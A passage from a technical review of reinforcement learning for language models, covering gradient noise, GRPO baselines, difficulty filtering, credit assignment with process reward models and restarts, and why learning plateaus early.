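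The reply explains convincingly why few bits can be enough for a model that is already close to the desired behaviour. But its description of the single bit as "all signal" is true only of the attempt as a whole. For the step that raises success from 50 to 60 per cent, each result carries 0.99 bits, of which only about 0.007 concern that step. For the step that raises success from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, only about 0.00007 bits concern the step. These amounts differ by a factor of 110, the same factor that separated 400 attempts from 44,000.

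### Baselines and larger groups

A baseline removes the part of the noise that comes from the general level of the rewards. How much this helps depends on the success rate and the reward values. With rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the average multiplies the variance of the update by about 1 − p, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 90 per cent this removes nine tenths of the variance, but at 1 per cent it removes only a hundredth, because failures already count as zero and the average is close to zero. With Pong's rewards of +1 and −1, the same subtraction at a 12 per cent success rate removes 58 per cent of the variance, so the program needs fewer than half as many games, although a baseline can't make up for missing successes.

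GRPO's baseline seems to break the condition that a baseline must not depend on the action just taken, since the group's average includes the attempt that it is judging. Bay and Yearick show that this is harmless. Subtracting the average of all G attempts gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the other G − 1. With 16 attempts, the update is about 6 per cent smaller and otherwise the same. (Whether a baseline can change the behaviour that a learner finally settles on is a separate question.)

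GRPO next divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with large groups, this division raises the share of the total update contributed by very hard and very easy problems (success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent) from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent on their 215,608 problems.

Larger groups reduce the noise at every success rate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the variance of the update from one problem. For a baseline that averages the other attempts in the group, it is proportional to

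p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

where n is now the size of the group. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many attempts. The derivation assumes that an attempt's reward is uncorrelated with the size of the change it calls for in the weights, an assumption they support with a statistical test.

Errors also cancel across updates, so a larger batch isn't automatically better than more updates from smaller batches at a lower learning rate. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches reached a target score in up to 29 per cent less time when the learning rate was retuned to match. Part of the gain came because hardware generates answers more efficiently in bulk. When the learning rate stayed the same, training with the larger batch was slower overall.

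### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

A good step is easiest to detect on problems of middling difficulty. The variance is highest at p = 0.5, but the effect of a good step is also largest there, and it grows faster than the noise. For example, a step that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 raises a 50 per cent success rate to 60 per cent, a change that takes about 400 attempts to detect. The same step raises a 1 per cent success rate to about 1.5 per cent, which takes about 8,100 attempts to detect. Starting from 90 per cent, it takes about 1,300. Patel notes that programs trained by playing against copies of themselves get this benefit without anyone choosing problems, since an opponent of similar strength keeps the success rate near 50 per cent.

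Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model from Alibaba. They first trained it on 1,100 worked solutions, then used GRPO with 16 problems per update and 16 attempts at each. In the filtered runs, they kept only problems whose success rate over the 16 attempts fell within a chosen range, and drew more until 16 qualified. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

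| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Any with both successes and failures | 27.3 |
| Success rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |

The model scored 20.2 before reinforcement learning, so the best band increased the gain from about 6 points to about 10. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 41.8 with the 30 to 70 per cent band and 39.6 with plain GRPO.

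Filters that removed only the hard problems or only the easy ones did worse than no filter, scoring between 23.8 and 25.9. Bae and colleagues attribute this to a loss of balance between rewarding good attempts and penalising bad ones. That doesn't fully explain the results, because one of these filters removed only the groups in which every attempt failed. Those groups gave no signal about correctness, so replacing them should have helped, yet the score fell from 26.3 to 24.9. This suggests that differences of a point or so are mostly chance. On AIME, a competition benchmark that is one of the five, all the scores are multiples of about 3.3 points, the value of one problem out of 30. The steady rise across the bands and the similar result with the larger model are better evidence than any one comparison.

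Filtering also requires extra attempts. The narrowest band overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but the model had to make so many more attempts to fill each batch that training took longer overall. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the number of extra attempts by first making 4 to 8 at each problem, then making the rest of the group only if the problem looks neither hopeless nor trivial.

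Filtering problems by success rate seems to matter more than the exact range chosen. *QUBRIC* (2026), which studies training on answers scored against rubrics, used problems with success rates of 20 to 50 per cent in its main experiments. Removing this filter lowered the score on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 points. A range of 10 to 30 per cent also did worse than the main one, but it left only 3,500 training examples instead of about 8,000.

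### Moving attempts between problems

Another option is to keep every problem and vary the number of attempts at each. Nguyen and colleagues predict each problem's success rate from earlier results on similar problems, then divide a fixed total of attempts to minimise the combined variance. Problems with predicted success rates near 50 per cent get the most attempts, and those near 0 or 100 per cent get few. They trained three models on a set of mathematics problems, averaging 8 or 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on AIME.

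Most scores improved, some by a lot, but a few fell. With 8 attempts per problem and the baseline that leaves out the attempt being judged, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 AIME rose from 3.4 to 9.7 per cent. In the same setting, the share of 2025 AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter version solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 45 to 34 per cent.

The largest gains need some caution. With even allocation, the small model scored 3.4 per cent with the leave-one-out baseline and 7.9 per cent with the ordinary group average. By Bay and Yearick's identity, those two baselines give the same update apart from a factor of 8/7. Unless other settings differed, a 4.5-point gap between nearly identical methods means much of the 6.3-point gain could be chance.

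Li and colleagues instead shift attempts from problems the model has mastered to hard ones, giving some of them up to 93. They value each problem by the chance that its group of attempts will contain both successes and failures, multiplied by an estimate of how much one update would then raise its success rate. For a success rate of p, that estimate is p(1 − p)², which is highest when p is one third. Hard problems need many attempts before a mixed group becomes likely. A problem with a 1 per cent success rate has an 8 per cent chance of producing a success in 8 attempts and a 61 per cent chance in 93. With the total number of attempts unchanged, scores rose by 2 to 4 points on average, and Li and colleagues estimate that dividing attempts evenly would have taken about twice the computation to reach the same scores.

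The two methods treat hard problems in opposite ways, and gains have been reported for both. Both spend fewer attempts on problems the model already solves nearly every time, which may account for much of the benefit. Minimising variance favours problems that are informative now. Li and colleagues object to dropping hard problems because a model has most to learn from turning failures into successes, and late in their own training run about 20 per cent of groups still contained no success.

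## What happens to credit when attempts are long, and can it be assigned more finely?

An outcome reward gives every action in an attempt the same credit. As attempts get longer, a smaller share of that credit goes to the actions that decided the result, an effect called *credit dilution*. Researchers have proposed many ways to assign credit to individual steps, and most replace the single final reward with an estimate of how each step changed the chance of success.

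### One decisive action in a thousand

Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 actions, each a choice between two moves that the policy picks with equal probability. Only action 412 affects the outcome. One move there always leads to success and the other always leads to failure. The success rate is therefore 50 per cent, so with a baseline of 0.5 a success counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5.

Under Williams's rule, the score at every action changes by 0.25 after each attempt, ignoring the learning rate. At action 412, the change always favours the good move, because a success makes the good move more likely and a failure makes the bad one less likely. At the other actions, the direction of the change is random. If the learning rate is low enough that the policy stays nearly the same, the changes add up as follows.

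| Attempts | Change at action 412 | Typical change at any one other action | Combined size of the other 999 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 7.9 | 250 |

The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squares. The useful part of the update becomes as large as the noise only after about as many attempts as actions.

If each position has its own scores, this noise is harmless. The policy drifts a little in choices that don't matter, but it learns action 412 as fast as if that were the only action in the attempt. In a neural network, however, positions share weights, so a random change made for action 700 also disturbs the probabilities at action 412. The learning rate then has to be low enough for the noise to average out, which slows learning at the one action that matters.

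A thousand actions is short for a language model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on problems from the AIME competition. Most of those tokens aren't real choices, though. If the policy is nearly certain of the next token, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero and the token adds almost no noise. Zhang puts the number of decision points in a competition problem at 20 to 100.

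### How the noise grows with length

The AI researcher Eric Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected a statement he had made on a podcast. He had said that treating each token as a separate action gives noisier updates than treating the whole answer as one action, because variance grows with the square of the length. His correction is that this growth depends on the length of the answer, whichever way one counts the actions. The update for a whole attempt is a sum of T terms, one per token. The variance of a sum is

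sum of the T variances + 2 × sum of the T(T − 1)/2 covariances

A covariance measures how much two terms tend to be high or low together. With 1,000 actions there are 1,000 variances and 499,500 covariances. In the worst case, every covariance is as large as the variances, and the total is 1,000 + 2 × 499,500 = 1,000,000 times the variance of one term. This factor is T² for T = 1,000 actions, so the growth is quadratic.

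Jang doesn't spell out when the variance grows more slowly, but this follows from the form of the terms. Each term is the reward, minus any baseline, times a derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. The next derivative averages zero whatever has happened so far in the attempt, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The derivatives of two different actions are therefore uncorrelated, even if the actions share weights. Only the reward can make the terms correlated. It doesn't in the 1,000-action example, because the reward minus the baseline has the same size (0.5) after a success or a failure, so the variance grows in proportion to T.

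In the worst case, an attempt succeeds only if all T actions are right, and failures count as zero. Only successes then change the policy, and each pushes all the actions in the same direction, so every covariance is as large as it can be. Most tasks fall between this case and the previous one. If the average update to the decisive action stays the same, doubling the length doubles the number of attempts needed in the previous case and quadruples it in the worst case. Rare successes bring a task closer to the worst case, which is another reason to train on problems of middling difficulty.

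No multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere, since the variance also depends on the covariances, the baseline and the mix of attempts. Zhang says this in a later chapter of the survey, but in an earlier one wrongly gives linear growth as a general rule and concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse with 100 turns.

### Rewards and predictions along the way

The simplest remedy is to credit each action only with rewards that come after it. In a full match of Pong, a move in the fifth rally can't have affected the first four points, so counting those points only adds noise to the judgement of that move. But this helps only if there are rewards along the way. Jang shows that when the only reward arrives at the end, every action comes before it, so the update doesn't change. He adds that per-token rewards for language models are hard to compute and often misspecified,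 so companies usually score the whole answer.

When a task provides no rewards along the way, a learner can use predictions of the reward from a *value function*, such as the second network that PPO trains. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction, plus any reward received at that step. A step that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 earns +0.3, whatever happens afterwards. The credits for a whole attempt add up to the final reward minus the prediction made at the start.

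PPO usually blends these predictions with the actual outcome. Relying more on the predictions reduces the noise, but their errors then distort the update. Zhang calls accurate value functions for language models notoriously difficult to train, since one network has to read thousands of tokens and produce a reliable estimate at every point.

RUDDER, a method from 2019, used predictions in a related way. It trained a model to predict the final return from the part of the attempt seen so far, and gave each step the change in that prediction as its reward. This moved the reward from the end of the attempt to the moment when the result became predictable. Zhang traces several methods for language models back to this idea, including one that trains a very small network to estimate progress towards the goal from 0 to 1 and rewards each increase.

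These methods share a weakness because their predictors learn what correlates with success, which may not be what causes it. Suppose a model writes "this checks out" after sound derivations. A perfect predictor's estimate would already have risen during the derivation. A weaker predictor that can't evaluate the derivation but can detect the phrase raises its estimate at the phrase, so the phrase gets the credit. Averaging over outcome rewards avoids this error.

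### Restarting from the middle

A more direct way to measure a step's contribution is to have the policy finish the attempt many times from just before the step, and many times from just after it. The difference between the two success rates is the step's effect.

Take the problem "A jacket costs £80 after a 20 per cent reduction. What did it cost before?" The answer is £100. A model writes three steps and gets it wrong:

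1. The price now is the original price less 20 per cent.
2. The reduction was 20 per cent of £80, which is £16.
3. £80 + £16 = £96.

GRPO would penalise all three steps equally, though the first is true and the third is a correct sum. Suppose instead that the model restarts 20 times from each point, with these invented results.

| Restart from | Correct answers out of 20 | Credit for the step just taken |
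|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 11 | |
| After step 1 | 12 | +0.05 |
| After step 2 | 1 | −0.55 |
| After step 3 | 0 | −0.05 |

The restarts from the middle identify step 2. Its difference has a standard error of about 0.12, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The +0.05 for step 1 is indistinguishable from noise, since its standard error is about 0.16. By the formula from the previous section, confirming a true effect of 0.05 would take about 800 restarts from each of the two points.

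Restarting the policy repeatedly from the same partial answer lets us compare different continuations of the same text. Ordinary training with outcome rewards rarely provides this comparison, because two long answers to the same problem almost never reach exactly the same intermediate text.

They can also find a decisive step quickly. In the 1,000-action example, we could restart ten times from action 500. If the decisive action has already happened, all ten continuations end like the original attempt. If it is still to come, the chance that all ten still end that way is about one in a thousand. Each test therefore rules out half of the remaining actions, so ten tests, or 100 continuations in total, are enough to find action 412. Each test would need more continuations if several actions each partly determined the outcome.

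VinePPO (2025) brought restarts to language model training. It replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of several continuations sampled from each restart point in the answer. According to Zhang, it outperformed its own PPO baselines on two sets of mathematics problems. The main objection is the extra computation, because the number of added continuations is the number of restart points times the number sampled from each.

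### Models that score steps

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step of a solution. Its scores serve as process rewards, so nobody has to restart attempts or check steps by hand during training. In an early comparison, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one scoring model on whether the final answer was right and another on people's verdicts on every reasoning step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of the step-by-step version at about 8 per cent. The comparison tested how well the models judged candidate solutions, which is easier than serving as a reward that another model is learning to maximise.

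Human verdicts are expensive, so later projects labelled steps by restarting attempts partway through. Math-Shepherd (2024) marks a step as correct if enough of the continuations from it reach the right answer. OmegaPRM (2024) reduces the computation with a divide-and-conquer search, much like the halving above. Even so, *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one series of process reward models for mathematics needed about three million sampled attempts.

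Math-Shepherd's labels measure how promising the position is after a step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that adding up such labels as rewards can favour the wrong solution. It also proves that rewarding each step by the change in the success rate, which is the step's advantage, always works, whichever policy provides the continuations.

A two-step task shows why. Route A leads to a position where one choice always succeeds and the other always fails, and the current policy picks between them at random. Route B leads to a position where every choice succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The policy also picks between the routes at random, so its initial success rate is 65 per cent.

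| Route | Real success rate | Sum of success rates after each step | Sum of changes in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the good choice | 100% | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = +0.35 |
| B | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | +0.15 + 0 = +0.15 |

Adding up the success rates ranks route B above route A, although B is worse. The sum penalizes route A because the current policy often makes mistakes there, even when the attempt being scored goes on to make the good choice. Adding up the changes in success rate always ranks the routes correctly, because the total equals the real success rate minus a starting value that is the same for both routes.

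Adding up step rewards also encourages padding. If a process reward model gives each safe, trivial step a score of 0.9, a solution with 20 such steps and one fatal error scored 0.1 totals 18.1, while a correct solution in five steps totals 4.5. PURE (2025) avoids this by valuing each position at the lowest step score still to come, so the padded solution gets 0.1 and the short one gets 0.9.

### Fluent but wrong

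A process reward model is a trained network, and it makes mistakes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a typical one. The problem was to find the largest value of a fraction in four positive variables, and the correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The language model assumed that all four variables were equal and answered 3/4. Its argument was orderly and used plausible inequalities, and the process reward model gave it 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for failed attempts at the problem.

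Adding such scores directly to the outcome reward gives every failed attempt a sizeable bonus. To prevent this, they subtract the average score of the failed attempts in a group from each failed attempt's score, and leave the successful attempts unchanged. The attempt above receives 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. Failed attempts get no bonus on average, but the scores still rank them.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 8 attempts per problem. Their full method also lowers the score when confidence fluctuates from step to step. These are some of the results, in per cent.

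| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Step scores, not centred | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
| Step scores, centred among failures | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

Without centring, the step scores did slightly worse than the outcome reward on two of these benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks tested, they beat it on three and lost on three. Centring improved results on most of the six. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the centred version was best on three benchmarks, but on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0, compared with 66.0 for one of the outcome-only runs. The comparison counts attempts but not the computation needed to run the process reward model, which is larger than the small model it trains.

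Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced noise, arguing that subtracting the average leaves the average update unchanged, as an ordinary baseline does. That argument fails because this baseline applies only to failures, whereas an ordinary one applies to all attempts. Taking about 0.6 from every failure and nothing from the successes widens the gap between them, which amounts to a larger outcome reward. Their results support this reading. In a version with 4 attempts per problem, subtracting one average from all the attempts gave 63.8 per cent on MATH-500, and subtracting it only from the failures gave 74.1. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving more weight to the final answer and less to the steps. The fluent attempt still gets a small bonus for looking better than the other failures.

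Successful attempts raise the opposite problem, since an outcome reward gives a poor solution as much credit as a good one that reaches the same answer. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, give a bonus to correct attempts that resemble an expert's solution. They measure the resemblance by comparing how training on each text would change the model. Failed attempts get no bonus, so fluency can't make up for a wrong answer. The paper reports consistent gains on competition mathematics, with less than 9 per cent extra training time.

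However, the bonus favours attempts that use the expert's method. On six problems where correct attempts used identifiably different methods, average similarity was 0.45 for those that shared the expert's method and 0.13 for the others. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the measure detects the reasoning strategy and not the wording. It also means that training would favour one valid method over another only because the expert used it.

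### Corrections that the model proposes itself

A low score marks a step as bad but doesn't provide a better one. In intervention training (InT), Yang and colleagues show the model one of its own failed attempts and a reference solution, then ask it to find the first error and write a single replacement step. Comparing two texts is easier than solving the problem, so a model can often do this even for problems it can't solve.

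They tested the corrections with restarts on 334 problems that the base model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had failed in all 128 attempts.

| Restart from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Just before the first error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Just after the first error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the error, plus the correction | 80 | 1.56% |

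The correction raised the success rate about twentyfold. (The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but 29 solved problems out of 334 would then mean a success rate of at least 0.27 per cent, so the exact ratio is doubtful. The rise from 29 to 80 problems is clear enough.)

The two middle rows show a limit of restarts. The model did about as badly when restarted from just before its error as from just after it. Restarts therefore measure almost no harm from the error, because the model would almost certainly have failed anyway. A method that credits steps only by comparing the model's own continuations would hardly penalise this error. The correction shows how much the error matters by supplying a better step that the model rarely produces by itself.

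For training, Yang and colleagues kept 1,076 problems where a correction had led to at least one success. They first trained the model to imitate its own text up to the error, followed by the correction. They left out the rest of the solution because including it nearly halved the number of problems solved in a test. Then they ran GRPO for 400 updates. The four test sets in the table are all competition mathematics, and on two of them a problem counts as solved if any of eight tries succeeds.

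| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the base model. Plain GRPO accounts for almost 12 of those points, and the test used only 40 problems. The averages here exclude the score on the training problems, which the paper's averages include. InT adds about 3 points to GRPO on the four test sets and about 15 on the training problems, so much of the gain was specific to problems whose corrections the model had seen.

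Training the model to imitate whole reference solutions gave worse results than not training it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the base model being unlikely to produce those solutions, so that learning them disrupted its existing behavior. A correction, by contrast, is usually under 200 tokens in attempts that average nearly 7,000, and the model generates the rest of the text itself.

The method needs the reference solutions. The same model's corrections solved 80 of the 334 problems with them and 47 without them, so the fine-grained credit comes largely from information that the outcome reward does not contain.

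### Do outcome rewards need more data?

Jia and colleagues ask how much a learner loses, in principle, when it sees only the total reward. They consider a fixed collection of n attempts, each with H steps. Every step has its own reward, but the records show only the sum. Their method looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the records, then passes the filled-in records to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. The resulting error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

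H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

|R| is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. To keep the error below ε, n must grow in proportion to H³ · C / ε². Attempts that are twice as long therefore require up to eight times as many records. That is polynomial growth, and far better than the exponential growth that many people expected.

The condition concerns C, the *coverage coefficient*. Each action in each position has a ratio of how often the policy in question takes it to how often it occurs in the records, and C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the records come from a policy that flips a coin at each of 20 steps, and the policy we want always makes the right choice. If a position is defined only by its step number, each right choice is twice as common under the policy we want, so C is 2. Comparing whole attempts would give a ratio of 2²⁰, or about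 a million.

Comparing totals across attempts can expose large errors in how a rule divides credit among steps, when many attempts pass through the same position. In a single attempt, a rule might give early steps 0.3 too much and later steps 0.3 too little, and the total would still match. But across attempts, the same late steps follow different early ones, so an error that cancels in one combination shows up in another.

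This argument depends on attempts being able to reach the same position again after they diverge. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the position is all the text so far, so two answers that differ in one word never return to the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO (a method for training on preferences), that the coverage condition for tokens essentially becomes the one for whole attempts. In the coin-flip example, C would be about a million. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to a robot or a board game than to a chain of thought.

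The theorem also shows only that the records contain enough information for a method that can search through all the candidate rules, not that a given algorithm will find the answer. GRPO does no such search, and may learn slowly or stall on data from which another method could learn. Jia and colleagues suggest that if process supervision does better in practice, the algorithms are probably the reason.

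That conclusion goes a little too far for mathematics problems. In the theorem, process rewards just add up to the total reward. A person who marks step 7 of a solution as unsound adds information that the final result doesn't contain, and the theorem doesn't cover the value of that information.

A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies a learner that collects its own attempts. It proves a similar polynomial bound, again under a coverage condition, though the algorithm is computationally inefficient, as the paper notes. But the total reward is not always enough to learn efficiently, even when attempts are short. The paper constructs a two-step task whose reward depends on d hidden numbers. Given a reward at each step, known methods need a number of attempts that grows with d², but any method given only the total needs a number that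 grows exponentially with d.

### Acting over many turns

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run code or edit files, then read the results before continuing. Zhang describes a typical attempt as taking 10 to more than 100 turns and totalling 100,000 to a million tokens. In one reported set-up for software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. An outcome reward gives the same credit to choosing which file to repair as to formatting the final message.

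Assigning credit within an agent's attempt is difficult for reasons besides length. Restarting a mathematics solution from the middle requires only the text, but restarting an agent means restoring the files, web pages and databases as they were at that point. That may be impossible if a web page has since changed or the agent has sent an email. Process reward models are also harder to build for agents, because whether a search was a good idea often depends on what it returned.

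Agents also see only part of their surroundings, so an action that looks bad afterwards may have been sensible given what the agent knew. Zhang notes that most current methods don't separate poor decisions from missing information. He also proves that a record of texts, actions and rewards can be insufficient to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. In his example, the action always occurs together with a hidden condition and every attempt succeeds, so the record fits both a world in which the action helps and one in which it harms.

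This result applies to judging past actions from records. It doesn't undermine the averaging argument for outcome rewards, because the policy's random draw can't depend on information it doesn't receive. The comparison remains fair, though it may be very noisy.

Some evidence suggests that the noise harms training. Zhang describes an "echo trap" reported for RAGEN, a system for training agents, in which agents trained on outcome rewards alone settled into repeating the same actions. Zhang treats this as a failure seen in one study, not as a general law. In the experiments with a Wikipedia-searching agent described earlier, removing the scores for intermediate steps also hurt performance badly, though it wasn't clear why.

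Most remedies for agents assign credit to whole turns instead of tokens. GiGPO (2025) looks for turns in different attempts that started from the same situation, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares what followed from each choice. This gives the benefit of restarting from a situation without having to restore it, and it improved on GRPO in a simulated household and shop. It needs situations that recur, which are much rarer in open-ended work. SWEET-RL (2025) trains a second model to judge each turn with access to the correct answer, which the agent never sees.

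CARL (2025) trains only on the turns where the policy was most uncertain. On the tasks tested, it matched training on every turn with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. It assumes that only uncertain choices matter, which fails when the policy is confidently wrong.

Several methods from 2026 ask a language model to read the finished attempt and predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given turn. This avoids restarting the real environment, but the prediction may be wrong. Zhang recommends restoring the real environment for a sample of turns and checking the predictions against what actually happens.

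## Why is learning slow at first even without sampling noise?

With unlimited attempts before each update, a learner could compute the average update exactly, without sampling noise. It would still learn slowly at first if its policy rarely took the right action, because the average update would then be tiny.

### One right action and one wrong one

Take a single decision between a right action, which earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one, which earns 0. One score z controls the probability p of the right action:

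p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the right action succeeds, so p is also the success rate. Under Williams's rule, the average update to the score is α · p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀), and here q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. If we measure time t as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate α, and each update is small, the score rises at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p)

A small rise in the score raises the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, because that is the slope of the formula for p. Multiplying the two rates gives

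dp/dt = (dp/dz) · (dz/dt) = [p(1 − p)]²

A rare action gains probability slowly for two reasons. Its score rises slowly because the policy seldom takes it, and a given rise in its score adds little to its probability. At p = 0.001, the success rate grows by about a millionth per unit of time, compared with a sixteenth at p = 0.5.

Integrating the equation gives the time from a starting probability p₀ to one half:

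T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

For p₀ = 0.001, the terms are about 1,000, −1 and +14, a total of 1,013 time units, or about 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The learner spends 905 of those units below a success rate of 1 per cent and only the last 13 rising from 10 to 50 per cent. On a graph this looks like a long plateau followed by a breakthrough, although the learner follows the same smooth equation throughout.

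### What GRPO's division changes

With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what the division does to the equation:

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]² / √(p(1 − p)) = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

(In the paper, p is the share of wrong answers, which changes only the sign.) The time to reach one half is now 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)).

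| Starting success rate | Time to reach 50%, Williams's rule | Time to reach 50%, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 |

A right action that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn under Williams's rule, but only about three times as long under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 32 at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, but only by 2 at 50 per cent. Raising the learning rate for every problem would not achieve this, because a rate high enough to shorten the plateau would be far too high for problems of middling difficulty in the same batch.

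The division also changes what the learner maximises. Williams's rule maximises the success rate, p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO maximises something close to arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives 2 arcsin √p as the exact objective when GRPO knows the true mean and standard deviation. On that scale, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent counts about seven times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

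The figure of 63 assumes groups large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a group of 64 attempts that contains any success nearly always contains exactly one, so its measured standard deviation does not shrink as p falls. The average speed is then proportional to the square of p again. With groups of 64, the average update would take about 140 time units to raise the success rate from 0.1 per cent to one half.

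Rad and colleagues also give an equation for problems with several right and several wrong answers, each with its own score. The speed becomes [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) multiplied by the sum of two probabilities: that two right answers drawn at random are the same, and that two wrong ones are. With one right and one wrong answer, the sum is 2, because two scores now move apart instead of one. With ten equally common answers of each kind, the sum is 0.2 and learning is ten times slower. Each right answer receives only its share of the updates, and its small probability limits their effect. A language model's answers share weights, so having many answers probably slows learning less than this.

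All these times leave out sampling noise, which Rad and colleagues treat as random fluctuation around the path that the equation describes. (Later sections discuss whether a learner with noisy updates still converges, and what a faulty verifier does to the equation.)

### When the second-best action gets in the way

The best action gains probability at every update when there are only two actions, but with three it can lose probability for a long time.

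Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that a softmax policy following the exact gradient does eventually settle on the best action. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, one best action and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall in average reward after t updates is at most

1 / (c² · t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. They also prove that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so the 1/t rate cannot be improved. The two-action equation has the same tail: as p approaches one, the remaining error shrinks like 1/t. (Under GRPO's version it shrinks like 4/t².)

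Learning can be slow despite the 1/t rate because c can be very small. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so it nearly always takes the worst action, and its average reward is 0.149.

As before, each action's score changes in proportion to the action's probability times its margin over the average reward. This product is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038 for the second-best. The second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast because the action is nearly as good and five times as likely to be chosen.

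The best and second-best actions both become more likely at first, as the worst action's probability drops sharply. The best action's probability rises to about 3 per cent within the first 50 updates, then falls to about 0.4 per cent as the policy shifts towards the second-best action. By then the policy's average reward is about 0.9. The best action earns only 0.1 more than that, and the policy hardly ever takes it, so each update barely changes the best action's score. The learner needs more than 7,000 updates to leave this plateau.

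If the two better actions swap starting probabilities, so that the best has 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. Both learners use the exact gradient, and both are wrong at least 94 per cent of the time at first. They differ only in which of the two better actions starts out more probable.

The bound greatly overestimates how many updates the actual run needs. With c at 0.004, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 600,000 updates.

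### Delays that multiply along a chain

Many tasks require a series of decisions, and a delay in learning one of them can delay the others. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task in which these delays multiply. They prove that the learner needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07. Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of positions in the task, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The discount factor γ is a number just below one, and a reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γ^k of its value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*, is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks: 100 steps if γ is 0.99. It appears in the exponent of an exponent, so the time grows faster than exponentially with the horizon.

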